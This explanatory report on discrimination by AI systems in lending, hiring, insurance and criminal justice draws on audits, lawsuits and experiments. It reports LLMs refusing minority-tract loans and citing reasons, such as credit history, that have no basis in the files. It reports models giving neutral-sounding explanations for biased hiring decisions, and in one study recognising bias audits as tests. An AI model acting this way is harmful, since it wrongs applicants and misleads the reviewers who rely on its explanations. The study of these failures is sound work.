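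Both versions of the prompt gave the same applicant income, debts, loan amount and loan-to-value ratio (the size of the loan compared with the value of the home). They differed in two lines, which gave the tract's income relative to the metropolitan area and the minority share of its population. The researchers accepted a match only if the tract incomes were within a 10% tolerance, so the minority share was the main difference. A small part of any gap could still reflect income.

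This produced 8,373 pairs. Four models judged both versions in each pair under four prompts, for a total of 267,936 evaluations. Three of the models were general-purpose (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B). The fourth, Llama-Open-Finance-8B, was a version of Llama with further training in finance.

Under the plain prompt, three of the four models refused the minority-tract version more often. The gap was statistically significant in all 15 combinations of state and group for Llama-3.1-8B, in 13 for Llama-Open-Finance-8B and in 11 for Qwen2.5-7B. The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points, for Hispanic tracts in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the minority-tract versions and 34.0% of the white-tract versions of the same applications. Mistral-7B had significant gaps in only two combinations, and both were small.

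This is discrimination rather than a debatable standard of creditworthiness, because the applicant's finances were identical in each case. A borderline applicant could lose a loan because of who their neighbors are.

The researchers also tried three instructions meant to prevent bias. A general one told the model to comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal ban on discrimination in lending. An explicit one said that neighbourhood demographics must not influence the decision or the reasons. The third told the model that it was a fair-lending examiner and that any such influence was illegal. The table gives the average gap in refusal rates, in percentage points.

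| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 12.0 | 8.8 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| General instruction | 10.3 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Explicit instruction | 5.6 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Examiner role | 14.1 | 9.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

The explicit instruction more than halved the gap for Llama-3.1-8B but did little to narrow it for the other two models with large gaps. The examiner role widened the gap for three of the four models. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that a prompt about discrimination may draw a model's attention to demographics without stopping it from using them.

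All four models were small and open, with seven or eight billion parameters, so the figures don't describe the strongest systems or the ones lenders are most likely to use. The prompts also lacked credit scores, savings and employment history, so the models may have relied on the neighbourhood more than they would with a full file. The researchers put every prompt in a chat format that was not native to at least three of the models, which could have weakened the anti-bias instructions in particular.

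### Reasons for refusal and the growth of "Other"

When a model refused an application, it had to choose reasons from the nine standard codes that US lenders report, such as debt-to-income ratio, credit history, collateral and "Other". Agarwal and colleagues compared the reasons only in pairs where the model refused both versions.

Even then, the minority-tract version usually received more reasons. Mistral-7B, which had shown almost no gap in its decisions, gave an average of 3.47 reasons for Hispanic tracts in New York and 2.56 for the matching white tracts. An audit of approval rates alone would have missed this difference, which matters because an applicant with more listed faults has more to fix before applying again.

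Some of the extra reasons had no basis in the file. Llama-Open-Finance-8B cited credit history in 52.6% of refusals for Black tracts in Georgia and 45.9% for the matching white tracts, although the prompt contained no credit information. Every one of those citations was an error, and the difference between the two rates was also discrimination. Llama-3.1-8B cited collateral in 39.7% of refusals for Hispanic tracts in New York and 25.4% for white tracts, although the loan-to-value ratios were identical. The paired neighbourhoods had similar incomes and differed mainly in their racial and ethnic makeup, which weakens a lender's possible defence that location affects how easily a house can be resold.

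The models did not learn these patterns by copying the lenders' treatment of the same files. Agarwal and colleagues compared each model's reasons with the real lender's using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of reasons on both lists divided by the number on either. If the lender cited debt and collateral and the model cited debt and credit history, the similarity is one third. The average similarity ranged from 0.21 to 0.40. For three of the models, the reasons given for the minority-tract version, which the lender had actually seen, usually matched the lender's slightly less well than the reasons given for the altered version. So the reasons a model added for minority tracts were mostly ones the lender had not given.

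"Other" was the vaguest code. Under the plain prompt, Mistral-7B used it in 51.3% of refusals for Hispanic tracts in New York, compared with 7.7% for white tracts. Across the four models, "Other" was significantly more common for the minority version in 20 of 60 combinations of model, state and group. That number rose to 35 with the general instruction against discrimination and to 29 with the examiner role, but fell to 15 with the explicit instruction to ignore the neighbourhood, so whether it rose depended on how the request for fairness was phrased.

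Qwen2.5-7B changed the most. With the general instruction, it gave refused applicants from Black tracts in Illinois fewer reasons on average than their white-tract counterparts (4.39 against 5.21). However, it cited "Other" in 68.1% of the Black-tract refusals, compared with 41.7% for the white tracts, and cited nearly all the specific reasons less often, so the lower count may not be an improvement.

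A specific reason gives an applicant something to check. If the woman in the mortgage example reads "foreclosure" in her letter, she can make sure that the record is hers, send proof of the layoff and ask about an exception. If she reads "Other", she doesn't know whether to look for a mistake in her file, pay down a debt or object to a policy. A reviewer at the lender who sees only that code doesn't know either. Federal rules require a lender's stated reasons to be specific, and Agarwal and colleagues think an unexplained "Other" comes close to breaking those rules. Their paper cites an analysis of mortgage records by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, which found that human lenders also gave "Other" more often to applicants of colour than to comparable white applicants.

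### Group preferences in hiring

Audits of hiring have mostly found smaller gaps, and in recent models the gaps tend to favour groups that human employers have disadvantaged. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models on real job postings. GPT-3.5-turbo was the only one that favoured white-sounding names, and it also favoured men, by 1.92 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Ten of the 12 later models with results for sex favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no gap by race or sex.

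Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in how developers train models after the first stage. That is plausible, but only one model in the panel dates from 2023, so there is little evidence of how models behaved before those changes. They also point out that a preference for Black or female applicants is unequal treatment, as the older preference was.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, September 2026), which tested mostly newer models, found hardly any preference between groups. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5. The applications differed only in the name. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, Black applicants scored slightly higher than white applicants,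 by 0.047 points on a five-point scale, and shortlisting rates differed by 0.2 percentage points.

Models can recognise a test like this, which is a problem for any audit. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same profile under four names and later asked what the request had been for, the models usually described it as a check for fairness or bias. They always ranked the four candidates equal, but they did the same when the only difference was a hobby. The researchers therefore also built rankings of candidates whose qualifications really differed, rotating the names so that each race appeared equally often at each level of quality. When models were asked to explain these disguised rankings in their own words, they called them fairness tests only 2% of the time. The disguised rankings showed no racial preference either. The data were precise enough to rule out all but a very small penalty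 in hiring, but not in lending or triage.

The order of the list had at least as much influence as race. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 positions on average, more than the largest difference between groups in the same rankings, though the data are not enough to establish that order had the larger effect. An employer who worries about race but leaves the order of applications fixed may be overlooking a larger problem.

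A model that shows little bias with a short prompt may show more in a real hiring system. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) began with prompts under which models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet showed little bias, helped by instructions not to discriminate. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or a requirement to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, consistently in favour of Black and female candidates, even though the prompts still included the instructions not to discriminate.

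Removing names would not have eliminated the bias, because membership of an alumni network at a historically Black college was enough to produce a gap between matched applicants. The models' written explanations gave neutral reasons for the biased decisions, so a recruiter who read the explanation for one candidate would have had no reason to object.

Karvonen and Marks had more success by altering the model itself. They found the direction in its internal activity that distinguished text about different groups, such as Black and white people, and shifted the activity for each new case to the midpoint along that direction. Gaps fell below 2.5% in every test, and usually below 1%. But the method requires access to the model's internals, which employers that rent a commercial model do not normally have.

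The direction of a preference can also depend on what the auditor asks for. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had five mostly older or smaller models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. The male versions received estimates 0.98% to 2.82% higher on average. However, the versions differed in their descriptions as well as in names, titles and pronouns. For example, the man might be "decisive" and the woman "empathetic". When the researchers used the same descriptions for both on 300 résumés, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in four of eight combinations of model and assigned role. Where that effect was detectable, it made up between a third and three fifths of the gap, and the adjectives and similar wording accounted for the rest.

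Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran ten audit tools on the same ten models. When forced to choose between equal candidates from elite and working-class backgrounds, the models chose the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 decisions. They also tended to choose the woman when forced to choose between a man and a woman, but relied on male stereotypes when writing freely about people in various occupations. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to choose by sex at all, which may be the best answer, but an auditor can't score it. The tools' rankings of the most biased models agreed no better than chance, so an employer can't safely buy the "fairest" model based on one score.

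An audit's result can also depend on which cue signals the applicant's group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research by Tonneau and colleagues, covering 14.8 million prompts, in which different signals of the same group changed models' answers in ways that only partly overlapped. So although Vohra and Ravikiran's lending test found no gap between names, the same models might still respond to a neighbourhood's minority share.

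### Sensitivity to irrelevant changes

A model that reacts to a changed name might react to any change. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined how models rank résumés against a job post and summarise them for a recruiter, two steps that come before a hiring decision. Its design drew on interviews with companies that use language models in hiring. The summaries showed meaningful differences more often when the researchers changed a candidate's race than when they changed the candidate's sex. Rankings were highly sensitive to both changes, but they could be about as sensitive to edits unrelated to race or sex.

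*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) also found that the open models best at recognising strong candidates still reversed a large fraction of their screening decisions when the résumé was reworded without any change in the candidate's competence.

An audit therefore needs a control, such as a third version of the application with a trivial edit. Suppose a model changes its decision in 8% of pairs when the name changes and in 8% when a hobby does. If the decisions that change with the name favour each group equally often, the model is unreliable but has no group preference. If three quarters of them favour one group, the model is unreliable and also favours that group. Rejected candidates have a grievance either way, because a model that turns people down over trivial details is making arbitrary decisions, even if it does so at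 the same rate for every group.

### Preferences that apply to everyone

A model can treat every group alike and still apply a standard that many people would dispute. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, measured such standards on a European marketplace for freelancers. They created 10,800 profiles of software developers, covering every combination of features such as skills, experience, daily rate and first name, and matched each with 16 projects. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which the marketplace used, rated each candidate's chance of being hired on a ten-point scale. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one changed the score. This extends the matched-pair comparison to many features at once.

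Too little experience lowered a candidate's score by up to 2.25 points, and poorly matched skills lowered it by up to 0.69. Having no record on the platform lowered it by 1.19 points, equivalent to about 12 percentage points in the chance of being hired. Female and Arabic names made almost no difference on average, at 0.002 and 0.001 points.

The model also marked candidates down for charging less than the client had offered to pay. Its explanations sometimes treated a low rate as a sign of inexperience, even though the profile stated the candidate's experience. Hoffmann and colleagues note that a low rate may instead mean that someone needs work urgently, and that passing over such people could be a loss to clients too. The penalty for having no platform record is easier to defend as a prediction, but it falls on every newcomer, who can't build a record without being hired first.

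A model can judge groups by different standards and still show no average gap between them if the differences cancel out. Among candidates who matched the project perfectly, those with Arabic names scored 0.026 points lower than European men, but the model penalised them less for inexperience and more for a weak reputation. These differences illustrate the effect, though they are tiny compared with the main penalties.

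Employment gaps are a more familiar dispute. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BiasLab*, asked ten models in 12 languages how far they agreed with pairs of opposite statements, on a scale from −2 to +2. One statement was that people who have had an employment gap do just as well once hired as people who haven't, and its opposite was that they don't. The score is half the difference between the two levels of agreement:

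score = (agreement with the statement − agreement with its opposite)/2

GPT-5.2 averaged 1.71 on the statement and −1.85 on its opposite, for a score of 1.78. All ten models favored candidates with gaps, though DeepSeek V3.2 did so only weakly, at 0.34. According to the paper, no published study has compared how the two kinds of candidate perform once hired, so the models took a position on an open question.

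*BiasLab* also reports preferences for female managers, remote work, a four-day week and AI-assisted hiring. But by the paper's scoring, GPT-5.2 rejected both the claim that men are more effective managers (−2.00) and the claim that women are (−0.98), as did most of the other models. That looks more like a reluctance to generalise, stronger when the claim favours men, than a preference for women.

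These are stated views, and a model that defends candidates with employment gaps might still give their résumés lower scores. To find out, an employer has to test the screening prompt itself with pairs of résumés that differ only in the gap.

Some preferences that models share have no moral content. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write cover letters for the same candidates and nine models score them. The scoring models largely favored the same writing models, and they consistently gave lower scores to letters from two small models that run free on a laptop. The effect shrank when the scoring models also saw the candidate's CV, but in the worst pairing it still pushed about 1.8 of 25 well-qualified candidates below weaker ones. An applicant of any race or sex who can't afford a better writing tool would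 face much the same disadvantage at many employers.

### Which of these a matched pair can detect

An audit detects only the effect of the feature it varies. Suppose a model scores applicants out of 10 and passes those who score 6 or more.

| | No career break | Career break |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 7 | 5 |
| Woman | 7 | 5 |

An auditor who changes only the applicant's sex finds no difference, with or without a career break, and correctly reports that the model treats otherwise identical men and women the same. This test can't detect the penalty for a career break because both applicants in each pair have the same work history. Changing only the career break reveals a penalty of two points but doesn't show whether the penalty is fair. That depends on whether breaks predict worse performance and, if they do, on how far an employer should hold them against people who took time off to care for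 a parent.

A model can apply the same penalty for a career break to men and women and still reject a larger share of women. Suppose 30% of the women and 10% of the men have had a break, and the model rejects only those applicants. Then 70% of the women and 90% of the men pass. The women's rate is 78% of the men's, below the four-fifths threshold for adverse impact used in US employment practice, although no woman would have done better as a man with the same record. *PopResume* (2026) proposes a way to separate differences in outcome that arise from job-related qualifications, which the law may permit, from those that arise from stand-ins for race or sex. Someone still has to decide whether to treat a career break as a job-related qualification or as a stand-in for sex.

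An auditor would also have to vary the reason for the break to find out whether the penalty is rigid. If the score stays at 5 whether the applicant was caring for a parent, recovering from an illness or travelling, the score does not reflect circumstances that many people think should count. The mortgage audit could not test this because its files contained no personal history. A lender could test it by varying only the stated cause of a foreclosure.

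## What records of systems in use show about applicants, patients and defendants

Records of systems in use concern real people, unlike audits, which use invented or altered applications. But the records usually contain less information about why a person succeeded or failed.

More than 80% of US employers and virtually all Fortune 500 companies used AI tools in hiring, according to numerous surveys mentioned in a Reuters report, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (Claims Journal, 2026). A few vendors supply many of these tools. In May 2023, more than 60% of the Fortune 100 used algorithms from a single vendor, HireVue, according to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026).

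Employers that have AI hiring tools may not use them. More than 11,500 organisations use software from Workday, which sells systems for managing staff and recruitment, but each customer can switch the AI features on or off. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says that 112 of the employers that the people suing it applied to had enabled a disputed feature, and nearly 500 had not.

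### Three million applicants to pymetrics

The strongest record comes from pymetrics, a vendor that screened applicants for other companies. Bommasani and colleagues obtained data on about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people submitted for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The vendor supplied the data but could not edit or veto the research.

Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games that measured traits such as risk-taking, trust and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics built a scoring model by comparing the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role with random profiles from its database. The model gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1, with a cut-off of 0.5. On average, it recommended 58.2% of the applicants for a position and turned down 41.8%, the same rejection rate as in the earlier example of three employers.

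A person at the employer formally made each final decision, but positions attracted 2,404 applications on average, and spending two minutes on each application would take 80 hours. Bommasani and colleagues therefore count applicants who were not recommended as rejected. They could not observe what hiring managers did, and this assumption may be too strong for some employers. In research they cite on smaller applicant pools, people ranked in the bottom half still made the shortlist 18% to 31% of the time.

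The researchers first looked for adverse impact. Besides falling below the four-fifths ratio, a group's selection rate must differ from the most successful group's by too much to put down to chance, which the researchers judged with this formula:

z = (s₁ − s₂)/√(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. The gap is statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

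Suppose a model recommends 18 of 40 Black applicants (45%) and 96 of 160 white applicants (60%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.75, but z is −1.7, so the gap could be due to chance. With the same rates among 100 Black and 400 white applicants, z is −2.7 and the position shows adverse impact.

Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from white applicants. The ratio is 0.90, which would not prompt an investigation, and pymetrics's researchers had reported a similar result. But the guidance is meant for individual jobs, and an overall average can hide large gaps between groups. For example, a vendor could recommend only men as doctors and only women as nurses and still have equal overall rates for men and women.

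When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions, against Asian applicants in 5.3% and against white applicants in 0.5%. These figures are corrected for the disparities expected by chance when testing hundreds of positions. Without the correction, the figure for Black applicants is 17.6%. The affected positions were popular and received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants. If the models had recommended Black applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 applications would have advanced.

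About 60% of applicants did not state their race, and the researchers left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who did. They think they probably undercounted the problem. Adverse impact does not by itself prove unlawful discrimination, because an employer may have a business reason for the test. The researchers also could not tell whether a fairer model would have served the same purpose. But a matched-pair audit that changed only an applicant's race would have missed the adverse impact, since the models scored only how people played the games.

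### Rejection by every employer

People who applied to several positions often got the same answer each time. Of those who applied to four, 10% were recommended for none, as were 4% of those who applied to ten. If each position independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the figures would be about 3% and 0.02%. These estimates are rough because some positions were much harder to get than others. Bommasani and colleagues calculated a better baseline from the positions' actual rejection rates. For every number of applications they examined, the share of people rejected everywhere they applied was higher than this baseline.

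One reason is that pymetrics stored the results of the games and reused them for 330 days, so a single bad performance could count against someone in every application during that time. Also, 42 models served more than one employer, so an applicant could receive the same score from two companies, but few people applied to two employers that shared a model. Most of the excess seems to come from different models that weighted the same results in similar ways.

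Another possible reason is that some applicants were less suitable than others, and employers with entirely separate systems would also have rejected them. To check their baseline, the researchers used an experiment in which the economists Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Rejection by every company was about as common there as chance predicts. But the economists had made the résumés about equally attractive, so there were no weak candidates for every company to turn down. Real applicants differ more, so the comparison can't show how much of the excess in the pymetrics data comes from sharing a vendor. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge having no independent measure of applicants' quality.

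The researchers also asked whether rejected applicants could have succeeded elsewhere. A scoring model always produces the same result from the same data, so the researchers could have pymetrics run applicants' data through models for jobs those people had never applied for. They drew 1,000 people at random and obtained results for 939 of them on 495 models. Each of the 939 received at least 52 recommendations.

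That offers limited reassurance, because people apply for far fewer than 495 kinds of job. If the least successful person had picked ten of the models at random, they would have had about a one in three chance of failing all ten.

A second simulation was more realistic. For each person, the researchers listed all the models used to assess anyone who had been assessed by one of the same models as that person, assuming that such people have similar preferences and constraints. The list averaged 145 models. They then simulated applications to a given number of models from that list. Applicants needed 25 applications to bring the rate of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions had been independent. A recommendation would only have put them in the pool that a recruiter considered, so getting an interview would probably have taken more applications.

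Some of these rejections may result from a contestable value choice. pymetrics's models in effect defined a good applicant as someone who plays its games the way an employer's current employees do, and employers influenced the models mainly by choosing which employees to train them on. An employer could instead have chosen only staff who had been promoted, or who had joined after a career break. To find out whom the employer's choice excluded, researchers would need to train a second model on a different set of employees and compare the results. The records contain only the models pymetrics built, so they can't show whether a moral default caused anyone's rejection.

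The models also date from 2022 or earlier and scored games, not résumés. The data don't show how often today's language models reject the same people.

### The Workday lawsuit

The best-known legal case about AI in hiring is *Mobley v. Workday*, filed on 21 February 2023 (Clearinghouse, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software, and that all of them rejected him. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later (Cooley, *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability*, 2024).

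The timing suggests that nobody read the application, but it doesn't show that AI assessed it. An employer can also have software apply a simple rule, such as rejecting anyone without a licence. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California draws this distinction in her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). She writes that if Workday's software only applied criteria that an employer had chosen, it would be no different from a spreadsheet, and Workday would not be liable as the employer's agent.

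The dispute is therefore about features that produce their own assessments. One, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a job posting with those in an application and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The complaint also alleges that Workday's tools draw on pymetrics. Workday says the connector involved only gives employers access to other companies' AI features.

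Lin's rulings have mostly concerned whether the case can continue:

- In July 2024 she refused to dismiss it. As Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains, she rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency but found it plausible that employers had delegated some of their hiring to it, which would make it their agent. She did not accept the claim that Workday intended to discriminate. The remaining claims are of disparate impact, which means that a practice neutral on its face puts a protected group at a disadvantage.
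- In May 2025 she let the age claim go ahead provisionally on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over, so that they could hear about the case and join it. More than 15,000 people have joined. The standard at this stage is low, and is close to asking whether the allegations are plausible.
- In June 2026 she held that California's law can apply to applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly took part in the discrimination from its headquarters there. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.
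- In July 2026, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she refused to let Workday appeal early against a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law.

The June ruling also let stand a claim that the software screens people out based on signs of disability or illness, such as gaps in employment. If illness caused many of the gaps, counting them against applicants disadvantages disabled people, much as penalizing career breaks disadvantaged women in the earlier example. A court can examine that effect without deciding how much a gap should matter in general.

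The radio station Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* that the applicants asked on 14 September 2026 to bring the case as a class action. On 10 November, Workday opposed the request and asked Lin to break up the age group. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. As of December 2026, the court has not found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

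Workday denies that it did. It says there is no evidence that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened most of the people who joined the age claim. It also says that the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion about what caused the rejections. Workday further argues that the applicants report the same rejections and silence whether or not the employer had enabled the disputed features. That is what one would expect if the features had no effect. But people who join a lawsuit about rejection have usually been rejected many times, by all kinds of employers, so their accounts are poor evidence either way. A proper comparison would include everyone who applied to either kind of employer.

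Workday has tested its products for bias and says the tests confirm that the products do not harm protected groups. The results might help settle the question, but the applicants can't obtain them because a judge ruled in June 2026 that lawyer–client confidentiality protects the testing data.

Workday says a human was always in charge, because recruiters and hiring managers at each employer decided whom to reject. Lin answered that software can take part in a decision without making it. An applicant with a "low" rating might count as having been denied a recommendation even if a recruiter took the final step. How often recruiters opened low-rated applications is unknown, but the volume makes it doubtful that they opened them all. The applicants, citing testimony from a Workday witness, say that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in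 2024 and made about 27 million offers.

### Insurers' refusals of care

In November 2023 the family of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth Group in federal court in Minnesota. Payerchin's *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*, published that month, describes a complaint about nH Predict that could involve thousands of people in 21 states. nH Predict is a scoring model that estimates how long a patient will need care, such as a nursing home stay, after leaving hospital. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans within the public insurance programme for older Americans. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the estimates to stop paying for care that the patients' doctors still considered necessary.

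UnitedHealth has said that nH Predict is a guide for planning a patient's care, and that its medical directors, who are doctors, decide what to cover. The plaintiffs allege that in practice the company relied on the model in place of doctors' judgment and pressed its staff to keep patients' stays close to the predicted length.

The most widely repeated claim in the case, that the model is wrong 90% of the time, comes from an allegation that more than 90% of refusals were reversed when patients appealed (Zachary 2026, *Your Denial Doesn’t Have to Be Correct*). That figure covers only refusals that were appealed, and according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. At that rate, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with no information about the other 99,800. Patients with the strongest cases may be the most likely to appeal, which would make the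 true error rate lower, but many people with equally strong cases may have been too ill to appeal. Either way, appeals that patients had to start themselves corrected very few decisions.

The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating more of its process. These figures don't depend on who appealed. The timing suggests that automation may have contributed, but a change in policy or in the mix of requests could also have raised the rate.

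In February 2025 the judge in the Lokken case dismissed several claims but allowed the plaintiffs to argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contract with them. The company's plan documents had said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so what those people did is now central to the case. In March 2026 a judge ordered the company to hand over documents about nH Predict. The central allegations remain unproved, but Potter (2026) writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that by late September the case had survived a major challenge and forced the company to disclose internal information.

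Records from Cigna, another insurer, give better evidence of what reviewers did. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) describes internal records of a system called PxDx. The system compared each claim with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for a given diagnosis, and sent claims that did not match to a company doctor to reject. Over two months in 2022, doctors refused more than 300,000 of these claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that doctors could sign off refusals in batches without opening a patient's file.

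Cigna's doctors had to sign each refusal, which made them gates in Baum and Laux's sense, but they could not have considered the individual case in 1.2 seconds. Cigna replied that PxDx is simple sorting technology, not AI, and that it speeds up payment for routine procedures. It also said that the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. Patients may still have to pay the bill. In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed parts of a lawsuit by Cigna members and let other parts go ahead.

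PxDx applied the same list to everyone, whatever the reason for an unusual test. That is one feature of a rigid default, although people at Cigna wrote the list, so it was a stated policy. It is harder to say what went wrong with nH Predict. If UnitedHealth stopped paying after three weeks and the patient needed five, the model may have predicted recovery badly, which is an error. Or the prediction may have been a fair average, and somebody decided that patients who recover more slowly should bear the cost, which would be a contestable value choice. A record of the date and the refusal looks the same in both cases, so an investigator would also need the model's estimate, its uncertainty and the instructions staff received about exceptions.

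### Judges and risk scores

Court records are more informative about the people in charge, because judges' decisions are public and researchers can compare them with the scores. Judges made the final decisions in all the studies described here.

In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The law recommended releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, but judges could do otherwise if they gave a reason. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson studied more than a million criminal cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). Judges changed how they set bail markedly at first, but the share of defendants they released rose only slightly, and over time they returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crimes before trial also increased slightly. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities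 in detention after accounting for regional trends within the state.

Unlike what happened at Cigna, Kentucky's judges evidently did not defer to the scores. This does not show that their overrides were good, because when a judge detains a low-risk defendant, nobody can observe whether that person would have come to court. Some overrides may also have been biased. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override the recommended release for Black defendants with a moderate score than for similar white defendants.

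In a later paper on Kentucky, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright separated the effect of the recommendation from that of the score by comparing cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions about 40% more common in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that a judge who releases someone on official advice will take less of the blame if that person commits a crime. A reviewer can therefore follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

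Imai and colleagues (2023) report a rare randomised trial in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge saw a risk assessment in randomly chosen cases before deciding on the defendant's release. On average, seeing the assessment made little difference to the decisions. Random assignment makes this result less likely than those of the Kentucky studies to be distorted by other changes in the courts, but it comes from one county.

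Virginia offers the clearest example of a disagreement about values. Judges there receive a risk score when they sentence people for certain non-violent felonies. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, by Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac (2024), found that judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores, but it found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Part of the reason was that judges systematically treated young people more leniently than their scores implied. The model gave young people high scores because they reoffend more often.

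Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame for what they do. This leniency is a mistake if the only purpose of a sentence is to prevent crime, but the judges seem to have weighed blame as well as the risk of reoffending, while the model predicted only reoffending. Stevenson and Doleac warn that earlier studies may have exaggerated judges' errors of prediction by overlooking aims other than preventing crime.

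The evidence for this reading is indirect, since it rests on a pattern across many sentences and not on the judges' stated reasons. The researchers could see the pattern only because they knew that the score counted youth as a risk and had each defendant's age and sentence. The pymetrics data record no comparable decision by a person, and none has yet become public through the insurers' lawsuits. The leniency also sacrificed some of the reduction in crime that the scores were meant to achieve.

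## Experiments on whether human reviewers correct a model

Outside the Dane County trial, court records show what judges decided after seeing a risk score, but not what they would have decided about the same person without it. An experiment can compare reviewers who see a model's advice with reviewers who don't. Researchers can also write the advice themselves, so they know when it is wrong or discriminatory.

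Human review can fail in two opposite ways. One is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it enough. A loan officer with this bias would sign any refusal the model recommended. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, researchers first described automation bias in aviation. The other failure is selective override, in which reviewers reject a model's advice mainly when it conflicts with their own preferences. For example, a loan officer might overturn refusals only for applicants he likes.

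### Professionals with a fair or a discriminatory model

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre looked for both failures in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024).

First, 528 members of the public acted as applicants. To simulate work, they did as many sums as they could in five minutes. To simulate borrowing, they received about €4.30, which tripled in value, and chose how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train scoring models that predicted who would perform well. The "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, while the "fair" models left out gender and nationality. Both generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser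 extent, Germans.

Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. One group worked alone, another saw the fair model's grades, and a third saw the generic model's grades. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen performed. The screen broke each grade down by characteristic, so a reviewer could see that being male had raised one applicant's grade and being female had lowered another's. The researchers also told reviewers that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate and that relying on the fair one would not.

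This warning made no detectable difference, and reviewers followed the two models equally. Without a model, the professionals favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. The preference for women disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the generic one. The fair model did not reduce bias by nationality, and reviewers who saw the generic model's grades discriminated against Italians.

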